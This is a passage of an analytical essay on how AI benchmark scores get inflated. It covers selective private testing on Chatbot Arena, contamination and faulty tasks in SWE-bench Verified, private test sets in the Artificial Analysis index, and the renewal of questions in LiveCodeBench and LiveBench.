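Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard snapshots from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers also wrote a program that recorded 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025, around 150 a day. In each battle, the program asked both models who they were and then voted for a tie. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so its votes should not have affected the scores.

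The program found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main leaderboard. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories, and they could not identify 14 of the models.

Models do not always identify themselves correctly. Several of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass each question to another model, replied that they were ChatGPT. The researchers caught this error and published the code names so that developers could correct other mistakes. Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its detailed reply. But Meta's count may be unusually high because the three months of data ended just before a major Meta release.

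### The luck in the best of 27

If a developer tests N identical models and keeps the highest score, that score will on average be too high by c_N standard errors, where c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. c_N is 0.56 for 2 models, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. If each model has 1,000 votes and a standard error of 11 points, the highest of 27 scores will be 22 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes per model, it would be 13 points too high.

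Each version of a model on Arena gets different questions and voters, whereas Baidu's ImageNet systems were all tested on the same photographs. The errors in the versions' scores are therefore largely independent, even when the models are identical, and the developer gets nearly the full benefit of choosing the version with the highest score.

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by the AI company Cohere, to the live Chatbot Arena site without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

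LMArena correctly replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. Each score had a 95% margin of about 21 points, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about 27% of the time. But a developer who can publish the higher of two scores still gains 6 points on average from this noise.

LMArena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* give fairly similar estimates of this effect. LMArena simulated 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of about 11 points. The paper's appendix estimates 17.7 points, using √(2 ln N) in place of c_N. That approximation is accurate only when N is extremely large, and the exact value of c_N gives 14.3 points.

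LMArena added that the luck disappears as new votes arrive. Votes cast after the release do work like a fresh test set, because the developer did not use them to choose the model. How quickly they correct the score depends on how many old votes it still includes. If Arena pools 1,000 test votes with 2,000 new ones, a 22-point gain from luck shrinks to about 7 points, and after 10,000 new votes it shrinks to 2. A developer that announces its rank on the day of release would still get publicity from the inflated score.

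### Versions that really please voters more

A developer would rarely test 27 identical models. The versions usually differ in their training, and voters will like some more than others. If their true scores have a standard deviation of σ_true and the standard error of each measured score is σ_noise, the best measured score exceeds the average version's true score by

c_N · √(σ_true² + σ_noise²).

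This gain is part luck and part real, in the ratio σ_noise² to σ_true². The table shows the result for 27 versions and a standard error of 11 points.

| Standard deviation of the true scores | Total gain | Luck | Real gain with Arena voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 20 | 46 | 11 | 35 |
| 40 | 83 | 6 | 77 |

The more the versions differ in quality, the more the developer gains from submitting the top scorer, and the less of that gain is due to luck, because the top scorer is more likely to be the best version. New votes will remove only the part due to luck.

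*The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the total gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary box, but at about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text and appendix. The larger figure seems to be left over from an earlier simulation. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that this simulation drew scores from a normal distribution instead of fitting them to votes, and that the result depended entirely on the spread chosen for that distribution. The later text describes a simulation that generates battles and fits Bradley-Terry scores to them, so 50 points is the better figure. When Singh, Nan and colleagues presented the finding at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, their slides gave no figure for the simulated gain.

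The new simulation still depends on an assumed spread in the versions' measured scores. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires one of about 65. Nobody outside the companies knows how much Meta's 27 versions differed, because Arena never published their scores.

The only direct evidence comes from a second test on the live site, where Singh and colleagues submitted two release candidates for the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Each was slightly better on different benchmarks. The two versions scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The confidence intervals overlap slightly here too, but two equally good models would differ by 38 points or more only about 3% of the time. Voters probably did prefer the second version, though a single pair is weak evidence of how widely versions usually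 vary.

The main disagreement is about this real part of the gain. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. Singh and colleagues reply with a simulation in which a developer who tests several models and publishes the best ranks above one whose models are better on average but who submits only one.

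Both arguments are sound, but they concern different uses of the ranking. When developers release the version that voters liked best, they help people who want a chatbot for the kind of conversation people have on Arena. But if one company tested 27 versions and another tested only one, the ranking may mislead people who want to know which company builds better models, or which model will do better at other work.

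### Unequal shares of battles

Battles also give developers data to learn from, because a company that runs its own model for Arena sees every question that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose licences may restrict their use, received 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open licences received 8.9%.

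LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the researchers' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%. The 8.8% figure is correct for fully open models but would be misleading for all downloadable models.

Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the recorded battles, while the highest figure for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was 3.4%. Each of these figures comes from a single day with 100 to 175 recorded battles, and taking each developer's highest day favours those with many models, for the same reason that the best of 27 scores is too high. But chance could not explain a tenfold difference. LMArena says it deliberately shows the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. It weights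 the votes to keep this from biasing the scores, but the favoured developers still receive extra questions.

### Training on Arena's questions

To measure how much training on Arena questions helps a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model for the same amount, varying only the share of examples taken from Arena battles. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with GPT-4o choosing the better answer. They also ran each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

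| Share of training data from Arena | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. If Arena's voters agreed with GPT-4o, this increase would add roughly 200 points to the leaderboard score. Most of the increase came from the first 30%.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with a language model as judge, so the result does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair because, although ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, the correlation could be weaker for models trained on Arena data.

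Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting to Arena. This would not be adaptive overfitting in the sense used for Kaggle and ImageNet, because the model should also do better on new questions from the same users. It may have learned to answer such questions well, which a multiple-choice test would not detect. The experiment is stronger evidence that Arena's data helps a developer do better on questions like Arena's.

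Repeated questions add to this advantage. Of the questions that reached Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer who has one month's questions has therefore already seen some of the next month's test, which is a mild form of contamination.

### Models that leave the ranking

Arena regularly stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The share was modestly lower for proprietary models (80%) than for the two groups of open models (88% to 89%).

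A retired model's rating is based on old votes, which can become a problem if the mix of questions changes. The share of questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model is good at Russian but was retired early, its rating doesn't reflect that strength. The Bradley-Terry method assumes that one model's chance of beating another stays the same, and combining votes from different periods can break this assumption.

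The researchers simulated four models answering two kinds of question, with the second kind gradually becoming more common. Removing one model halfway through changed the ranking. They chose extreme values, including win rates for one model against another of 10% on one kind of question and 80% on the other, so the simulation shows how removing a model can distort a ranking but doesn't measure how much removals have distorted Arena's.

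### Who could test, and who was complaining

Singh and colleagues accused LMArena of having an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena denied this. It said it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena had capacity for. It said large companies submitted more models because they built more. It also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

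The comparison with Cohere is weaker than it looks, because Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested private versions before their study and that the four it tested on the main leaderboard were experiments for the study. They learned about other developers' private testing only after writing to the organisers in November 2024. LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several versions, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear. Even with equal rules, a company that can afford to train 27 versions gains more from private testing than a university laboratory.

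The researchers had an interest in the outcome too. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The study began after they noticed that a Cohere model was appearing less often than they expected, and some of their proposals, such as keeping more open-weight models in the ranking, would help Cohere. They disclose all this in the paper. Accepting the count of private models requires little trust in the researchers, since Arena has the full records and did not contradict it. The training experiment is harder to check because it used Cohere's private data.

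LMArena first responded publicly that it published a score only for the model a developer released, so developers could not simply report their highest score. Willison found this response disappointing because a developer can test dozens of versions and release the highest-scoring one. TechCrunch reports that LMArena also rejected the proposal to publish the other versions' scores, saying it "makes no sense" to show scores for pre-release models. Sara Hooker, the study's senior author, told TechCrunch that LMArena had not disputed the preliminary findings when the researchers shared them.

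"The Leaderboard Illusion" was revised in response to some of LMArena's criticism. The later version includes the confidence intervals for the Aya models, which LMArena had complained were missing, and treats identical and differing model versions separately. The main conclusions stayed the same and were repeated at NeurIPS.

### How Arena changed its rules

In its reply, LMArena promised to state that all developers may test several versions, to mark retired models clearly, and to label a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label would remain until the released model had 2,000 new votes.

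The first two promises appear in LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 8 September. The label, now "preliminary", applies to every model that Arena tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of versions. But the policy no longer specifies a number of votes and requires only "enough fresh votes". With 1,000 test votes, luck would still inflate the score of the best of 27 versions by about 15 points after 500 new votes, and by about 7 points after 2,000.

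By 30 April 2026, the rules also covered models that appear on Arena shortly before their general release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires the developer to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one that will be released, make it public within two weeks of the score, and keep it available for at least 30 days. Arena removes the model if the released version differs. These requirements directly address what happened with Maverick. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer cannot stop the test.

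Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations. Arena fully adopted only the last one in the table.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all versions, with no withdrawals | Not adopted: developers get private results and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: several versions allowed, subject to capacity |
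| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Partly: "typically uniform" sampling, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Chatbot Arena had come closer to adopting the fourth recommendation in September 2025, when it was more likely to select models with more uncertain scores. It was also more likely to select models with higher scores, which the researchers had not wanted. Uniform sampling reduces the advantage of leading models but does not give extra battles to those with the most uncertain scores.

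Arena's later rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restrict the leaderboard to models that their developers make available worldwide. They also omit an earlier sentence that let developers choose a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) for public tests. Private testing of several versions continues without a stated limit.

If a developer tested identical models and published only the best score, a limit of three versions would reduce the part of that score due to luck from 22 points to 9. The limit would also reduce the real gain from choosing the best of several different models, which Arena regards as a benefit. Publishing every score would let developers keep that gain while showing readers how many versions they tested. Willison asked for a footnote beside the leading model giving the number of versions tested and the scores of those the developer did not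 release. An organiser could provide this even if the unreleased models were never made public.

Willison also discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to look at which models people use instead of how they vote. OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between companies' models, ranks the models by how much text its customers process with them. Those customers pay for the models they use and often run their own tests. But a single large customer could change the ranking by switching models, and the ranking reflects price as well as quality.

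### Two votes out of 57,477

A few points gained by luck matter more when the leading models are almost tied. Huang and colleagues examined how many votes someone would have to remove from past Arena data to change which model ranked first. Testing every possible combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and recalculated all the scores. The recalculation confirms every rank change they report, though a smaller set of votes might sometimes have been enough.

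Removing two of 57,477 votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. In a separate check further down the ranking, removing three votes swapped the fifth and sixth models.

Surprising defeats affect a score the most because the method adjusts it by the difference between the expected and actual results. If a model had a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nearly twice as much as a loss to an equal opponent. Even so, removing two such defeats for a model with 5,000 votes would add only about a quarter of a point, so the two versions of GPT-4 must have been practically tied.

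| Ranking | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this makes its ranking more stable. It also compares only six models, so the ranking may instead be more stable because its leader was further ahead.

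These are worst cases, in which someone removes the votes that matter most. Losing two random votes would almost never change the leader. The result shows that first place can mean very little when Arena ranks models by score alone, but not that either GPT-4 score was inflated. Ranks that account for confidence intervals should help, since near-ties then share a place, but Huang and colleagues found cases where removing a small share of votes ended a model's sole lead even under that system.

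Close scores also make cheating easier. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, could significantly change the top of the ranking. The cheater has to recognise a model from its anonymous answers, which other researchers have shown is possible. Singh and colleagues add that Arena tells developers their model's code name and when its private test begins, and that this could make it easier for them to manipulate votes.

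## Hidden and renewed tests for language models

Most benchmarks for language models reuse a fixed set of questions, unlike Chatbot Arena, where visitors write new ones every day. Reusing questions leaves a benchmark open to contamination, so organisers have retired public tests, kept questions secret, or replaced them on a schedule.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench measures how well AI systems fix real software. Each task comes from a resolved issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code. It passes if the change makes certain failing tests succeed without breaking others. The model doesn't see the tests.

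Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible, so engineers working with OpenAI reviewed 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the reduced set on 13 August 2024. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries by September 2025, 74 of them from industry.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The tests for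 49 of these required details that a correct repair did not need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never names, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. The tests for another 26 checked for features that the description did not mention.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could get without it would be 83.6%, not far above the record at the time.

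OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not explicitly requested in the issue. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct guess that the software had gained this parameter around version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of every task and up to 15 turns to draw them out of three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A judge model rated what each one revealed, and a second check of the worst cases confirmed that GPT-5 had not given too much away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce a repair or exact details of the description. Google's model did this from a task's identification number alone. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its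 score.

Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the effects do not simply cancel out, because contamination can help a model pass faulty tests. If a test requires a particular function name, a model that has memorized the original repair can supply that name and pass where an equally skilled model without that memory would fail. As models solve more of the tasks with sound tests, memorization may account for more of the remaining differences in their scores.

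The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate the scores of rivals, especially those with open models. That is possible, but OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, and anyone can inspect the faulty tasks.

OpenAI has also withdrawn its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI's probes had found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete repair. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety moved its dashboard to the benchmark. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and a separate group of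 engineers flagged 34.1%.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete repairs, which may explain some of these passes. Guessing and contamination could explain others.

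Retiring a test stops people from relying on its scores afterwards, if they follow the advice, but it does not prevent inflation while the test is in use. Outsiders need to trust the organisers less when a test is public, because they can check the questions themselves. They still have to trust developers to keep the answers out of training data, or rely on probes like OpenAI's to detect any that get in.

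### Leaders that solve the same tasks

The SWE-bench leaderboard stayed online after OpenAI's announcement. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the results shown on 30 July 2026 to test whether the order of the top entries is meaningful. The top two had each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten had all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish them.

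To compare two systems, Liu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks that both solved or both failed. Suppose one system alone solved b tasks and the other alone solved c. The difference is significant at the 5% level if, approximately,

|b − c| ≥ 1.96·√(b + c).

Neighbouring entries in the top thirty typically got different results on 61 tasks, so one needed a lead of about 15 tasks for the difference to be statistically significant. The typical lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. With typical leads and levels of disagreement, separating the leading pairs would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

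This result partly reflects how crowded the leaderboard is. The scores of the top thirty entries span a range of only 44 tasks, so neighbours could hardly be far apart. Of the 435 pairs in the top thirty, 194 differed significantly, or 41 after correction for the number of comparisons. The leaderboard can therefore separate some of the leaders from entries well below them. Liu and colleagues suggest publishing two or three broad tiers instead of exact ranks.

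Similarity between models helped protect ImageNet scores from overfitting. On SWE-bench, similarity also leaves few tasks that can separate the leading models. Removing the tasks that every leader solves would not help, because McNemar's test already excludes them. When Liu and colleagues tried a version of this, the spread of scores more than doubled, but there was still no significant difference between models with neighbouring ranks.

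With gaps this small, remembering the repair for one task would typically be enough to move an entrant up a place. Liu and colleagues looked for such contamination by checking whether the top ten did better on older tasks, which have had more time to enter training data. They found no detectable effect, but they acknowledge that a task's age is a weak proxy for contamination. They also cite research in which models given only the text of an issue identified the faulty file 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but only 53% of the time in projects the models had not seen.

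The ranking is also a poor measure of the language models, because each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and directs its work. Nine scaffolds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks. That range is more than three times the spread among the top thirty entries, although the teams also differed in effort and timing.

### Secret questions in the Artificial Analysis index

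OpenAI concluded that developers need more tests that experts write privately. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, had also been shifting its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, toward private tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added more private test sets "to prevent gaming". Version 5 of the index followed on 27 October, and Artificial Analysis (2026) described it as the first built mostly on private datasets.

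According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report from a Chinese technology news site, 60% of the weight now rests on private questions or hidden answers. This matches the list of tests in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*:

| Test | What it covers | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
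| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge and false answers | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics research problems | 10% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across business apps | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific computing | 15% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a computer terminal | 10% | No |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | 5% | No |

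IT之家 reports that the gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader grew from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 under version 5. Under version 5, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. This comparison counts Kimi as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. IT之家 concludes that private questions removed points that developers had gained by optimising for public ones.

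The scores for individual tests do not support such a simple explanation. The two most striking gaps that IT之家 reports are both on public tests. On HLE-Diamond, which makes up 10% of the index, Kimi scored 37% and Opus 68%, which put Kimi 3.1 points behind on the index. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with 63%. Opus cannot have scored higher than that, so this test explains at most another 4.4 points of its lead over Kimi. The two tests could account for up to 7.5 points of Opus's 12-point lead, although Kimi regained some points by coming first on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

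An earlier result also suggests that secrecy was not the main cause of the wider gap. AA-Briefcase is fully private, yet Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi's previous version came second on it in July, with a rating of 1543 to the leader's 1574. Much of the wider gap probably came from the change in subject matter, including more weight on practical tasks and harder science questions.

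Properly separating the two effects would require public and private versions of the same test, as GSM1k provided for school mathematics. A newly published test is also rather like a secret one, because no model could have trained on it yet. Some of Kimi's weakness on the new public tests could therefore come from losing an advantage it had on older ones.

Keeping questions secret mainly guards against contamination, but imperfectly. As with GSM1k, testing a company's model usually means sending it the questions. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* explains that FrontierCode's tasks use real open-source projects. Developers can train on those projects even if they never see the tasks.

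When tests are secret, outsiders also have to trust the organiser about the quality of the questions. Anyone can inspect the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but if the private tests had a similar share of broken tasks, only the organisers and anyone they give access to could find out. Artificial Analysis helps by publishing its methods, many of its grading instructions and a sample of the AA-Briefcase tasks, but a sample may not reveal the faults in the rest.

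Companies involved in these tests may also have a stake in the results. Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, created FrontierCode. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade AA-Briefcase, although all three companies have models in the ranking. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three models for each judgement to reduce favouritism. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, discloses that Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis. None of this shows that the results are biased, but readers cannot rule out bias by checking the answers.

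Private tests can be small because experts have to write and check each task. FrontierCode has 132 tasks. The top two open-weight models in IT之家's report scored 28% and 25.5%, a difference of about three tasks. As with SWE-bench, the order of two adjacent models on such a test is weak evidence of which is better.

### 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks

Even a secret test reveals information whenever its organiser reports a score. The ARC Prize is a visual-puzzle contest in which a program receives a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that connects the grids in each pair, and applies it to a new grid. Entrants submit code that runs offline, so they never see the private puzzles and cannot extract the answers.

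In their report on the 2024 contest, the organisers admitted that competitors had received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, which four contests had used since 2020. They warned that this risked overfitting.

Entrants could overfit unintentionally, for example by keeping a routine for symmetrical patterns because it raised their score from 30 to 31. Some winners also published their code, so later teams could start from routines that had already helped on the same 100 tasks.

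The set was also too small to score so many entries reliably. Even if entrants had finalized 10,000 programs before seeing any results, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would guarantee, with 95% confidence, only that every score was within about 25 points of its true value.

These figures show how much overfitting was possible, not how much occurred. Many of the programs were probably similar, which reduces the role of luck. Hardt's voting attack would also fail, because a randomly filled grid is almost never right. But the contest shows why keeping the questions secret does not prevent adaptive overfitting. Organisers also have to limit feedback, for instance with the Ladder, or replace the questions.

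In 2025 the ARC Prize introduced a new set of puzzles, with separate hidden tasks for the live leaderboard and the final ranking, so entrants no longer got feedback from the tasks that decided the prizes. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026) also discusses "indirect leakage through score reporting" as an issue for a future contest on satellite images.

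Artificial Analysis reports far fewer scores than a contest with thousands of submissions, but it publishes results for individual tests, which a developer can use to decide what to improve in the next model. This is useful guidance if the improvement carries over to other work, but it is adaptive overfitting if the improvement helps only with the tasks in the test, even though the developer has never seen a question.

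### Questions with dates

LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses each problem's publication date to deal with contamination. It collects programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and records when each one first appeared. The organisers can then limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends.

Publication dates also make contamination easier to see. If a model does well on problems published before a certain month and much worse on later ones, it may have learned the earlier ones in training. Jain and colleagues saw such a drop when they tested DeepSeek's coding models on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards. A sudden rise in difficulty could also cause a drop, but it should affect other models too.

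Using only recent questions makes scores less precise. The first version of LiveCodeBench had 400 problems from about a year of contests, so three months would provide only about 100. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is 5 points, compared with 2.5 for the full set. A model trained on very recent data may have so few eligible problems that its score is too imprecise to be useful.

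LiveBench, which White, Dooley and colleagues also introduced in 2024, covers more subjects. Its questions draw on recent mathematics contests, research papers, news articles and datasets, and all have answers that a program can check. Its organisers planned to replace all the questions about every six months. They also delay publishing the newest ones. The November 2024 update added 300 questions, which they kept private at first, so about 30% of the test was secret.

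Replacing questions limits both contamination and adaptive overfitting, because what developers have learned about a question stops helping once that question is removed. If a model had a 10-point advantage on old questions only, and the organisers replaced half of them, its total score would be inflated by 5 points. Developers can still submit selectively, but retesting the same model on the next set of questions would expose a lucky result.

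Outsiders can eventually inspect the questions in a renewed test, so they don't have to trust the organisers as much as they would with a permanently secret one. But they have to trust developers to report accurately when their training data ends. A new question may also closely resemble an old one, in which case its date offers little protection against contamination.

New questions of the same kind cannot keep a test difficult. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped LiveCodeBench, which dates its questions, and two other benchmarks from its index in January 2026. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the change as a move from saturated benchmarks to harder business tests. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so highly that it no longer separates them.

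### What renewal costs

LiveCodeBench can collect problems from contests, but other tests have no such supply. Reviewers made about 5,100 individual judgements in the original review for SWE-bench Verified and still missed at least 82 faulty tasks. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after 18 months. An organiser who wanted new tasks of that kind every six months would have to repeat much of this work each time.

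Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models now take only months to saturate tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) argues that developers have a much clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for creating meaningful new benchmarks.

Renewal also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 57 on its index. In October, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The index had changed several times in between, so the drop does not show that Moonshot's models had become worse. Version 4.3 alone replaced one test and upgraded another, according to Artificial Analysis. The leading score had also fallen from 73 to 50 when version 4 replaced version 3.

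Organisers can restore the comparison by running old models on the new questions, but this costs money, and some models are no longer available. Linking the tests statistically is cheaper. With version 5, Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index, which places the main language models released since November 2022 on one scale. IT之家 reports that the design of the Progress Index draws on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, using models scored on several tests to put the rest on the same scale.

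Linking tests on a shared scale makes their scores easier to compare, but it does not remove inflation from earlier results. If contamination has raised a model's score on an old test, the method may overestimate the model's ability or underestimate the test's difficulty.

### Publishing the record of each test

Liu and colleagues propose that organisers make any of these tests easier to check by publishing whether each system passed or failed each task, along with the exact versions of the model and scaffold, the number of attempts, and any changes to the scoring software. Outsiders could then recompute the ranking, find the tasks that no longer distinguish the leaders, and test which differences are larger than chance would explain.

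SWE-bench publishes the result for every task, so Liu and colleagues could study it without running any models. Its other records are less complete. Only 61 of the 134 entries on the Verified leaderboard have a single usable label for the model, and some entries use different names for the same model.

A published record alone would not reveal contamination, because a repair the model remembers from training passes the tests just as a new one does. It also would not prevent selective submission if developers could leave out unsuccessful attempts. Publishing the number of attempts would give readers some warning, as Willison's proposed footnote would on Arena, but the organiser would have to run the tests itself or trust developers to report the number honestly.

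Too much detail in published results can also help entrants overfit. On a test with secret yes-or-no answers, publishing a verdict for every question would give away the answer key after one submission, since anyone could reverse the wrong answers. The risk is smaller for programming tasks, because knowing that a repair failed does not reveal a correct one. The organiser of a secret test could hold back these verdicts until it retires the questions, then publish both. Outsiders could then look for broken tasks of the kind OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro and estimate how much those tasks had affected the ranking.
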